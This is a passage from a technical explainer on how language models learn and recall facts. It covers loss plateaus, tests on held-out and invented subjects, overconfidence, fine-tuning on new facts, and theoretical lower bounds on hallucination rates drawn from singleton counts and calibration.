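Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited memory. Memory used to store a fact can't also store a pattern in the web text, and the most useful patterns lower the average loss more than a rare fact does. An ideal model therefore stores patterns until the next one would lower the loss less than a fact would, and only then starts to store facts. A larger model reaches that point because it has enough memory to store the more useful patterns first. In their experiments, the lowest frequency at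 which a model learned a fact fell with the model's size to the power of 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare.

This theory describes a perfectly trained model. The real model may have been learning very slowly rather than not at all, since the training time needed for a given accuracy grew at least exponentially as the biographies' share of the text shrank. Either way, making each fact more frequent worked when longer training did not. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the text, a model with 410 million parameters recalled 0.4 per cent of the attributes of 1.28 million people. When the researchers removed half of the people but kept that share, it recalled 37 per cent of the remaining people's attributes.

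The curve can also be flat because the test uses unfamiliar wording. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a model on invented capitals in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". It completed 99.5 per cent of these sentences correctly, but got none right when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", even after four times as much training. They first trained another model on different capitals in five wordings, none identical to the test prompt. After the same training on the new capitals, it answered 97.7 per cent of the test prompts correctly. Before concluding that a model hasn't learned a fact, we should therefore also test it with the wording it was trained on.

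| Why the loss stays at the base-rate line | Effect of longer training | What else lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The recall circuit is still forming | The loss falls after a delay | Showing some subjects more often |
| The facts are too rare for a model of this size | Little or none | A larger model or more frequent facts |
| The test uses an unfamiliar wording | None in Jang and colleagues' experiment | Training on other facts in varied wordings |
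| The training text doesn't contain the facts | None, or the loss rises as the model becomes overconfident | Adding the facts to the training text or the prompt |

Only the last row is a limit for models of every size.

### Looking for plateaus in ordinary pretraining

In ordinary text, some facts are thousands of times more frequent than others. The loss on each fact would fall below the base-rate line at a different time, so the average loss could fall smoothly even if the loss on every fact had a plateau. The best evidence comes from OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish copies saved throughout pretraining. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that OLMo recalls many frequent facts early, and that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether the model recalls it.

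*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed OLMo-7B through 40 checkpoints. The model's most probable first token was correct 80 per cent of the time by checkpoint 5 for questions about locations, and by checkpoint 14 for questions about people's names. Well before checkpoint 14, the correct name was often among the ten most probable. There are far more than ten possible names, so the model must already have had some information about the individual subjects, and its loss on those questions was probably below the base-rate line.

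A shared plateau could also end before the first published checkpoint, which for OLMo-2 1B comes after 1,000 steps and about 3 billion tokens. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) repeated those 1,000 steps and tested the model every 200. On questions that compare two things, such as which is larger, the model was already relying on how frequent each one was. This shortcut is different from using the base rates of answers, but it shows how early such phases can occur.

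Comparisons of finished models suggest that predictions of rare facts can stay at the base-rate level throughout training. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. On obscure topics, small models produced correctly formatted references with invented content, as if they had learned the type of answer but not the individual facts. Recall improved with model size and topic frequency until it levelled off. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for real facts from Wikidata. Within each of three families of open models, larger models generally recalled facts about less popular subjects.

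These studies measured whether answers were correct, not how much probability the models gave them, so they can't show whether the loss stopped at the base-rate line. To find out, researchers would need to group facts by frequency and measure the loss on each group at closely spaced points from the start of training.

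## Testing predictions on facts the model never saw

We have used the base-rate line to judge how much a model has learned about the people in its training data. The line is just as useful for people who are not in that data. The best prediction for them is the base rate, so if a model's average loss on them is clearly above the line, the model is giving too much probability to its guesses.

### The held-out-subject test

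Researchers who control the training data can run the test in four steps:

1. Before training, choose some subjects at random and remove every text about them.
2. After training, measure the model's average loss on facts about these subjects.
3. Subtract the entropy of the base rates.
4. Measure the loss on subjects from the training data too, to check that the model has learned something.

Without the last step, a model that is still on the plateau would pass, because it gives everyone the base rates.

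Suppose a model knows most of the birthdays in its training data, and its average loss on 1,000 held-out people is 6.57 nats. The minimum is 5.90, so the excess loss is 0.67. Nothing in the training data favours one date over another for these people, so the excess comes from unjustified confidence. A model that put half its probability on a random date for each person would produce this result, with a standard error of about 0.01 nats.

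The model could also produce almost the same excess in other ways, such as by putting 0.9 on a random date for 30 per cent of the people and predicting the base rates for the rest. The entropy of the predictions helps to distinguish these cases. A calibrated model's average loss equals the average entropy of its predictions, because answers occur as often as the predictions imply. The table gives all figures in nats.

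| Prediction for held-out people | Average loss | Excess loss | Average entropy of predictions | Loss minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 for every date | 5.90 | 0 | 5.90 | 0 |
| 0.5 on a random date for each person | 6.57 | 0.67 | 3.64 | 2.93 |
| 0.9 on a random date for 30 per cent of people, 1/365 for every date for the others | 6.58 | 0.68 | 4.40 | 2.18 |

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* makes the same comparison for longer texts, testing whether the entropy of a model's output matches its log loss on human writing. For facts, the entropy should be measured over the whole answer, since a model that has invented the first half of a surname may be very confident about the rest. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3 models. After a model picked an unsupported token, its entropy halved in less than one token, but its error relative to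 a reference predictor took three to five tokens to halve.

An excess of 0.67 nats could also mean that the model has the wrong base rates. If it put half its probability on 1 January for everyone, its average loss would again be 6.57. To distinguish the two cases, we can average the predictions over all the held-out people. The average is nearly uniform if the model guesses a different date for each name, but it peaks at 1 January if the model makes the same mistake for everyone.

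Researchers can test a model that has already finished training on subjects it never saw by inventing them, since it is too late to hold any out of the training data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) did this for Pythia, a family of models trained only on a public collection of text called the Pile. To check that the invented names were new, the researchers took 1,000 names for each relation, half real and half invented, and counted how often each appeared in the Pile. Depending on the relation, the median count was between 112 and 1,989 for real names and between 0 and 2 for invented ones. Some invented names therefore appear in the training text, and a careful test would exclude them.

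An invented company has no true location, so we can't score the model's prediction against a correct answer. Instead, we can calculate the excess loss directly as the KL divergence from the base rates to the model's prediction, and average it over the invented names. This also removes the random variation that comes from scoring against particular answers. The base rates must come from the population that the invented names are meant to represent. For example, the birthplaces of people with encyclopedia entries would give the wrong minimum for strangers, because famous people are not a random sample of humanity.

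### Evidence that networks fall back on base rates

Before 2023, most researchers expected neural networks to make erratic and overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards what they call the optimal constant solution, the single prediction with the lowest average training loss for a network that ignores its input:

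f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here L is the loss, and the sum runs over the N correct labels yᵢ in the training data. For a classifier with log loss, Gibbs' inequality implies that the optimal constant solution f* is the base rate, meaning the share of each label in the training data.

The researchers trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs with added noise or sketches of the same objects. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training set. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell the two sets apart, and 1 meant it always could. The higher the score, the closer the networks' predictions were to the optimal constant solution. This held for three loss functions and several network designs, with some exceptions, such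 as images deliberately altered to fool the network.

For classifiers, they measured closeness by KL(q‖p), the divergence from the model's prediction q to the base rates p. Excess loss is the reverse, KL(p‖q). With 365 equally likely dates, KL(q‖p) cannot exceed 5.90 nats, while excess loss has no limit. The results therefore show that predictions tended towards the base rates, but not how far the loss was above the minimum.

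Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. The proposed explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants mostly determine the output. In small image networks, the constants alone produced outputs close to the base rates.

A year later, a group with some of the same members tested language models that had already learned many facts in pretraining. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. Some fine-tuning examples ask about things the model doesn't know. The researchers hypothesised that the model learns a "blind guess" for these examples, the one prediction that minimises the average loss over all of them, and later gives the same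 prediction for unfamiliar questions.

They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model, on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In the first copy's training data, the correct letters were evenly distributed. In the second's, they were evenly distributed for questions the model already found easy, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model's average prediction approached 25 per cent for each letter, and the second's approached 50 per cent each for B and C.

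Another experiment used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. When the unfamiliar training questions were labelled "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often to unfamiliar test questions. A control model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but not specifically on unfamiliar questions, and how often it declined did not depend on familiarity. The change therefore came from which questions had the label, not from how often the label appeared.

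Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, had similar effects. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four letters had an expected reward of −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost 3 points, and declined when there was no penalty for doing so.

The same pattern can cause errors in a reward model, a second network that scores answers during reinforcement learning. If its training data contain many true statements that it can't verify, it learns to give unfamiliar statements high scores. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training a reward model on samples from the same base model, Llama 2 7B. In those samples, statements about unfamiliar topics were mostly false and so had low scores. In biographies, the share of true facts was 47 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning,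 53 per cent after reinforcement learning with a standard reward model and 64 per cent with their reward model. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 45, 54 and 80 per cent.

The multiple-choice result should be interpreted carefully, because the average prediction can match the base rates even if no single prediction does. For example, a model could put a probability of 0.97 on a random letter for each question and 0.01 on each of the others. Averaged over many questions, its predictions would give every letter 0.25, but its loss would be 3.46 nats, compared with a minimum of 1.39. To rule this out, we need the loss on individual questions or the spread of the predictions, as well as their average.

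In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The models' stated confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other subject areas it tracked how strongly they favoured one answer. A model that strongly favoured a wrong answer therefore also predicted that it would get the question right. Training a model to recognise its ignorance on one set of questions may therefore not help with confident errors elsewhere.

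*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether models fall back on the more famous name when they don't know the answer, using questions that ask them to choose between two scientists. If they did, the wrong scientist should be the more famous one more often in the questions they got wrong than in the full set. Instead, the wrong scientist was more famous in 61 per cent of all the questions, but in only 45 to 57 per cent of those that models got wrong, depending on the model and settings. A preference for famous names therefore doesn't explain the errors, but models might still fall back on base rates, because a scientist's fame is not the same as the base rate of an answer.

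### Overconfidence about unseen people

The clearest evidence that models don't fall back completely on base rates comes from Zucchet and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies. They tested their model on 16,000 people it had never seen, whose attributes were drawn in the same way as those of the people in training. During the plateau, the model predicted the base rates for these people too. Shortly afterwards, as it began to learn facts about the people in its training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline of about 6.8 nats per attribute. The researchers plot this rise but don't state its size.

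The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data. On average, its most probable token had a lower probability, and its predictions had higher entropy. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can be detected to some extent, at least by comparing whole groups of people. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

They suggest the cause may be how the network stores facts. We can picture its memory as a table in which each name is a key. An unseen name may resemble several stored keys, so the network retrieves a mixture of their attributes. If so, storing more people in a network of the same size should bring the keys closer together and make unseen names harder to distinguish from stored ones.

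### How both findings can be true

A model can in principle avoid becoming overconfident. In one of their proofs, Kalai and colleagues construct a predictor that stores every answer in its training data and, for every other question, assigns equal probability to each plausible answer. It achieves exactly the minimum loss on held-out people. But this predictor always correctly distinguishes the questions in its training data from new ones, which a neural network has to learn to do.

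Unfamiliarity also meant different things in these experiments. In 2023, Kang and colleagues used inputs that looked different from the training data. Zucchet and colleagues built all their names from the same lists of 900 first names, 900 middle names and 1,000 surnames. With 64,000 people in training, an unseen person shares a first name with about 71 of them and a surname with about 64. A classifier trained to tell seen from unseen names would do little better than chance on new examples, because both groups' names come from the same lists. By that measure, the unseen people are familiar, even though the model has no information about their birthdays.

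In all three studies, networks were also less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The findings conflict only if we read the earlier results as showing that predictions reach the base rates for every unknown fact, which the experiments did not establish.

Training may matter too. The models in the 2024 study by Kang and colleagues were trained on unfamiliar questions throughout fine-tuning, so confident guesses about them raised the loss. In Zucchet and colleagues' standard run, only about three of the 64,000 people would still be unseen after 5,000 of the 16,000 steps, so almost nothing in later training penalised confident guesses about strangers. New names keep appearing in ordinary web text, which might make real models less confident about unfamiliar people. However, Zucchet and colleagues report that progressively increasing the number of people made little difference to the overconfidence,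 which counts against this explanation.

### Teaching new facts by fine-tuning

Overconfidence makes it harder to add new facts to a trained model. Suppose a model puts 0.9 on a wrong date for each new person. Training then has to remove about 2.3 nats of excess loss before the model does as well as one with no information about these people. Removing that loss requires changing parameters that also store facts about other people.

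Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people after it had learned the original 64,000. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when they added more new people. The model started to learn the new facts only after much longer training.

They then mixed biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, a method called replay. Replay did not prevent the early decline, but it helped the model recover some of the old facts, and the model could recall more of them at the end than without replay.

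The model's attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so it had probably not lost the ability to look up facts. The damage seems to be in the feed-forward layers, which store the facts. To check this, the researchers trained a small network without attention to match 8,192 random keys with 30 possible values. When they fine-tuned it on new pairs, it also forgot old pairs quickly and learned new ones slowly.

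Fine-tuning worked much better for people who had already appeared in the model's training data. In another experiment, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the others. By the end of the first stage of training, each of the other 120,000 had appeared about 11 times, and the model recalled about half of their attributes. Fine-tuning on these people raised that to nearly 70 per cent without the rapid forgetting. The difficulty therefore seems to come from storing new names rather than from fine-tuning itself.

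Fine-tuning on unknown facts can also make a model invent answers to other questions. In the 2024 experiments by Kang and colleagues, models that learned to give specific answers to unfamiliar questions also gave specific, mostly false answers to other unfamiliar questions. A developer who fine-tunes a model on thousands of obscure biographies may teach it to invent details about other people before it has learned the biographies. Putting the facts in the prompt avoids both problems because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

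### A few confident misses can dominate the average

Because log loss has no upper limit, a handful of answers can determine the result of a held-out-subject test.

Suppose a model gives the base rates for 99 per cent of unseen people. For the other 1 per cent, it is almost certain of a wrong date and gives the right one a probability of 10^−20, for a loss of 46 nats. The average loss is 6.30 nats, so the excess is 0.40, all of it from that 1 per cent. A test on 100 people has a 37 per cent chance of including none of these cases and finding no excess. If it includes two, the measured excess is 0.80. The standard error doesn't reliably reveal this problem, because a sample without any confident misses contains no evidence of them.

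*CELEUS* (2026) uses a method for estimating a model's average loss from a limited number of labelled examples. The method's guarantee depends on a known upper limit for the loss, which cross-entropy doesn't have. The paper therefore uses the highest loss in its pool of examples as the limit, and presents the results as an empirical comparison, not a test of the guarantee. The error rates stayed below the 5 per cent target, but the method needed more examples than when it only counted wrong answers.

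Some researchers avoid the problem by using ranks. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) compared many models' losses on different texts and found that outliers made its estimates unreliable. Replacing each value with its rank made the estimates much more stable. But ranks are not in nats, so we can't subtract the minimum loss from them.

For a held-out-subject test, we can limit the loss by mixing the model's prediction with the base-rate prediction, which is uniform for birthdays. If the mixture is 99 per cent model and 1 per cent uniform, no birthday can have a loss above ln 36,500 = 10.5 nats. The mixture is itself a prediction, so its expected loss still can't fall below 5.90 nats, and mixing never adds more than 0.01 nats to the loss on any answer. In the example, mixing reduces the excess from 0.40 to 0.05 nats, so 0.35 nats of the original excess came from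 extreme misses.

A model can improve on average while its worst errors grow. *Reliability Scales Inversely* found that larger models agreed with the reference predictor more often than smaller ones, but differed from it more when they disagreed. A report on unseen subjects should therefore give the average loss, the median loss and the share of very large losses.

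## Working out how often a model will state something false

A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has the lowest possible loss on an unseen birthday, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. The prediction is correct, since 1/365 is the right probability for every date. A false statement appears only when a program turns the prediction into a single answer. The minimum loss measures how much a model doesn't know. To work out how often it will state something false, we also need to know how the program picks an answer and whether it can decline to give one.

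### Two ways of picking an answer

A program can sample, picking each answer with the probability the model gives it, or it can always take the most probable answer. If the model's probabilities p(a) are accurate, a sampled answer is right with probability Σ p(a)², and the most probable answer is right with probability max p(a), which is at least as large. The table compares the two methods on examples from earlier sections.

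| Question | Minimum loss, in nats | Wrong when sampling | Wrong when taking the most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen birthday | 5.90 | 99.7 per cent | 99.7 per cent |
| Birthplace, with half of people from the capital and half from 100 other towns | 3.00 | 75 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Three dates with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 1.03 | 62 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 18 per cent | 10 per cent |

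The choice between sampling and taking the most probable answer matters much more when some of the training text says "I don't know". In our earlier example, where half the texts that raise a stranger's birthday say this, the best prediction gives the phrase a probability of 0.5 and each date about 0.0014. Sampling will then produce a false date 49.9 per cent of the time, while taking the most probable answer will always produce "I don't know".

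Even if 95 per cent of the texts gave a date, "I don't know" would still be the most probable answer, at 0.05 compared with 0.0026 for any single date. But most programs choose one token at a time. If the month comes first, the dates in a 31-day month have a total probability of 0.081, which exceeds the 0.05 for "I don't know". A program that takes the most probable token at each step would therefore name a month and then a day, and the date would nearly always be false. The theorems below concern sampling.

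### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala argue that the same probabilities that make a model good at predicting text can also make it state falsehoods. Their example is a post saying that someone had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can use these probabilities to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", which is useful, but a program that uses them to write such posts at random will produce mostly false ones.

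They call an arbitrary piece of information that could be true or false a factoid. Their simplest theorem assumes that:

- each document contains at most one factoid, and every factoid in the training text is true;
- false factoids vastly outnumber true ones;
- the training text gives no reason to think that one unseen factoid is more likely to be true, or to come up more often, than another;
- the model writes documents without a prompt.

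They also define calibration for whole statements instead of tokens. Factoids to which the model gives the same probability form a group. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives each group equals that group's share of real documents. Miscalibration is the amount of probability, between 0 and 1, that would have to move for this to be true.

Now suppose the missing mass is 0.2, so that one new document in five states a fact absent from the training text. A calibrated model has to give unseen factoids a total probability of about 0.2. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so about 20 per cent of what it writes is false. Kalai and Vempala estimate the missing mass from the singletons and prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

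hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The 300 is 3 divided by the 1 per cent risk that the bound fails. For lunches, the third term is negligible because there are so many things a person didn't eat. For birthdays, there are only 364 false dates for each true one, so the term is 300/364 = 0.82, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this level of certainty.

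No general lower bound on the hallucination rate can be much higher than the singleton share. To prove this, Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorises every fact in the training text. With probability equal to the singleton share, it outputs a random unseen factoid. Otherwise, it repeats a memorised fact. They note that the program is a terrible language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton share.

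### Recognising a false answer

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to cover questions and answers such as "I don't know", which they count as valid. Their version also applies to birthdays. It relies on the idea that generating valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them, because a model that reliably gives valid answers could also be used to recognise them.

They imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses from real text and the other half are false responses chosen at random. A classifier has to label each item as valid or false. Any language model can serve as the classifier. If every question has E false answers, it labels a response valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. For birthdays, this threshold is 1/364. With V as the number of valid responses to each question,

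error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that a response sampled from the model is false. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to responses above the threshold and the share of real text those responses make up.

The proof counts the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

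1. It accepts a false response above the threshold. This response makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model states it with a probability of more than 1/E. The model's errors above the threshold are therefore at least twice the classifier's.
2. It rejects a valid response below the threshold. Suppose such responses make up a share b of real text, and so b/2 of the test. The model gives everything below the threshold a total probability of at least b − δ. At most V/E of this can be on valid responses, because there are only V of them for each question and each has at most 1/E. The model must therefore state false responses from below the threshold with a probability of at least b − δ − V/E.

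Adding the two parts gives the theorem. Applying it to four models answering questions about unseen birthdays shows what it does and doesn't guarantee. As before, half the real texts state the date and half say "I don't know", so V is 2.

| What the model does | δ | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines half the time and spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the dates | 0 | 49.5 per cent | 49.9 per cent |
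| Never declines and gives every date the same probability | 0 | 99.5 per cent | 99.7 per cent |
| Declines half the time and otherwise always names the same randomly chosen date for each person | 0.50 | 0 | 49.9 per cent |
| Always declines | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first model makes the best prediction. The second has a δ of zero even though it never declines to answer, so having a small δ is a much weaker condition than making a good prediction. The third and fourth have the same δ, but one makes errors half the time and the other never does. Miscalibration makes a low error rate possible but does not by itself produce one, and being overconfident about its guesses does not lower a model's error rate.

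### Why training makes δ small

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make δ small. Multiply the probability of every response above the threshold by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. If P is the model's total probability above the threshold and Q is the true share of those responses, the expected loss changes by

−Q ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)P)

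The slope of this expression at s = 1 is P − Q, and its size is δ. Unless δ is zero, some small change to s would lower the loss. For example, suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.9 to responses that make up only half of real text. Setting s to 1/9 would reduce that total to 0.5 and lower the loss by 0.51 nats. If the network can make roughly this adjustment, training should already have made it.

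This argument concerns the expected loss on new text, but training lowers the loss on the training text. The two losses can differ when a model sees the same facts many times. Zucchet and colleagues' model became overconfident about unseen people as it learned about the people in its training data, and nothing in its training corrected this. The argument is therefore probably more reliable for a model that sees most of its text only once or twice.

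Anyone who can obtain the model's probabilities can estimate δ by comparing how often real and generated responses have probabilities above the threshold. The real responses should not come from the training data, because a model may give high probabilities to text it has memorised.

### The singleton bound

A classifier can do no better than chance on arbitrary facts that are missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove this by treating an unseen person's birthday as if it were drawn at random after training ends, which they can do because the training text contains no information about the date. Whichever dates the classifier accepts, it will be wrong half the time on average. Twice its misclassification rate is therefore about equal to the missing mass, which we can estimate from the singletons.

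Let S be the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, N the number of training examples, and s = S/N the singleton rate. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term 2/E is V/E from the earlier theorem with V = 2, since both the correct answer and "I don't know" are valid. The next term allows for random variation in which facts the training data includes.

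Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this bound. It is the predictor we met earlier, which memorises its training data and has no preference among the plausible answers to other questions. It declines as often as real text does. With the same 99 per cent certainty, it has

error rate ≤ s − s/(E + 1) + 13/√N

Suppose the singleton rate is 20 per cent, δ is zero, and the answers are dates, so E is 364. The results depend on the amount of training data as follows.

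| Training examples | Minimum error rate for any such model | Rate that the best-known calibrated model won't exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | No guarantee | 24.1 per cent |
| 1 million | 7.7 per cent | 21.2 per cent |
| 10 million | 15.3 per cent | 20.4 per cent |
| 1 billion | 18.9 per cent | 20.0 per cent |

For a million examples, the calculation is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.118 = 0.077. The gap between 7.7 and 21.2 per cent comes mostly from the safety margin in the proof, so it doesn't mean that models trained on less data make fewer errors. If δ were 0.1, every minimum in the table would fall by 10 percentage points, leaving no guarantee for a million examples.

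Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This is easy to misread, because the singleton rate is the share of training examples, not of distinct facts, whose fact appears exactly once. In our earlier collection of ten notices about six people, three people appeared once, so the singleton rate is 3/10, not 3/6.

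We can now compare the error rate with the minimum loss. Both are proportional to the missing mass. If a model never declines, remembers everything it has seen and makes the best prediction for the rest,

minimum loss = missing mass × log K

error rate = missing mass × (1 − 1/K)

With a missing mass of 0.3, as we estimated for the ten notices, the minimum loss is 1.77 nats and the error rate is 29.9 per cent. If there were 10,000 plausible answers instead of 365, the minimum loss would rise to 2.76 nats, but the error rate would rise only to 30.0 per cent. With two plausible answers, the minimum loss would be 0.21 nats and the error rate would be 15 per cent. The singleton bound would then guarantee nothing, because E would be 1 and the term 2/E would be 2.

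### Facts that appear many times

If every fact of some type appears at least twice in the training data, the singleton rate is zero and so is the guaranteed minimum error rate. Capitals and Einstein's birthday are close to this case. The proof treats the correct answer as if it were drawn after training, which doesn't work when the answer is in the training text. A model with enough memory can store the answer and give it every time without becoming miscalibrated.

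A lower bound of zero doesn't mean that a model will get these facts right, though, as the invented book and article titles mentioned earlier show. Kalai and colleagues explain such errors with a second bound, which replaces the misclassification rate with the lowest rate that any model of the same type could reach:

error rate ≥ 2 × lowest possible misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Some errors come from a model's design rather than from missing data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model makes the same prediction for both. If the prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

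Larger models have a similar problem with counting letters, because they process tokens rather than letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, found the one D by spelling the word letter by letter, without needing more training data about the word.

### How the result changes under other assumptions

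The singleton bound treats all plausible answers as equally likely, but real answers are often partly predictable, which lowers the error rate. Suppose 20 per cent of questions are about the birthplaces of unseen people, half of whom were born in the capital and half in 100 other towns. A model that samples from the best prediction will be wrong on 15 per cent of all questions rather than 20, and one that takes the most probable answer will be wrong on 10 per cent.

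The facts also need to be independent. When one fact determines another, as with the twins' birthdays earlier, counting singletons overestimates how much the model has to guess.

Kalai and colleagues' theory doesn't cover facts that can be worded in several ways, but they expect more errors on such facts. Different wordings also make singletons harder to count, because a program that compares strings would treat "3 May" and "May 3rd" as two facts that each appear once. The program should count facts rather than wordings, but in ordinary text it is hard to tell whether two sentences state the same fact.

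Two other simplifications probably make the bound too low for a base model. The theory assumes that training text contains no errors, but real text contains many, and models can repeat them. It also assumes that users ask about each subject as often as the training text mentions it. People may use chatbots to look up things that are hard to find elsewhere, which would raise the share of questions about missing facts.

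### Experiments on singletons and miscalibration

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested Kalai and Vempala's theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first used bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. Each fact was a film record listing an actor, a co-star, the title, director, genre and year. They trained each model on 10,000 records drawn from film data, had it generate another 10,000, and counted a generated record as false if it didn't match a real one.

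As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Miscalibration also increased, which is consistent with the theorem. If we ignore its smaller terms, the theorem implies a miscalibration of at least 0.5 when the singleton share is 100 per cent and the hallucination rate is 50 per cent. But the design of the models probably caused some of the errors. A bigram model no longer has access to the title or the actor when it picks the year, so it can easily combine parts of two real records into a false one.

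Miao and Kearns then changed the calibration without changing the singleton share. After training a bigram model, they counted a small number of its training records a second time. With a smaller training set of 5,000 records, counting 312 of them (about 6 per cent) twice halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting all the records twice had no such effect, because it left the proportions unchanged.

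They also fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies, with singleton shares between 15.5 and 99.8 per cent. In one experiment, with a share of about 28 per cent, they repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times near the end of training. The hallucination rate of one model, T5-small, fell by roughly 40 per cent, and its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy continued to improve slowly, but the hallucination rate stayed high.

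The best time to repeat the examples depended on the model. Late repetition helped both T5 models but increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, where early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. Repeating them both early and late improved none of the four models. The exact relationship between singletons, miscalibration and hallucination varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns don't recommend using the theorem as a formula for predicting error rates.

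The models in these experiments chose what to write about, so a model that repeats a few well-learned biographies more often makes fewer false statements, even if it knows nothing new. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model might bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. The same method would help less with a direct question about an unseen person, because the model can't switch to someone it knows and would have to decline to answer.

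### Does giving up calibration help?

A calibrated model has to hallucinate, and Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that being uncalibrated is not enough to avoid it. They keep most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions and define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Unlike miscalibration, this rate depends only on the model and the training data, so a developer can estimate it without knowing which unseen statements are true.

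One half of their result is immediate. All statements in the training data are true by assumption, so a model that states something false must have produced a new statement. For the other half, let U be the number of unseen statements and F the largest possible number of true statements. If a model gives any probability at all to unseen statements, then the chance that it gives some to a false one is at least 1 − F/U. For any ε between F/U and 1, they also prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − ε,

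hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − F/(εU))

For example, suppose there are a million unseen statements, at most 1,000 of them are true, and 20 per cent of what a model writes is new. Setting ε to 0.01, we can be 99 per cent sure that at least 18 per cent of its output is false. The formula doesn't include calibration. It applies whether the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements or concentrates it on a few, because most of them are false and the model has no way to pick out the true ones.

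Without assuming that unseen facts are equally likely to come up, Kalai and Vempala could only prove a bound that weakened as the training data grew. This left open the possibility that a large enough collection would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't weaken in this way, so it rules that possibility out. However, their version based on the missing mass is weaker by a factor of F + 1, where F is the number of true statements. With 1,000 true statements and a missing mass of 0.2, it would give a lower bound on the hallucination rate of at most 0.02 per cent.

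Their experiments provide limited support for applying this to chatbots. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and measured how often the output was new. Human and AI judges then decided whether each output could be a review. The share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But the judges checked only whether the text was plausible as a review, so a plausible but false review would have passed, even though that is what most people mean by hallucination.

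The theorem also applies only to facts that a model can't infer. A program that has learned to compare numbers can state that 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen that sentence. Its innovation rate is high, but it makes no errors. Kalai and Vempala therefore exclude such statements from their theory.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

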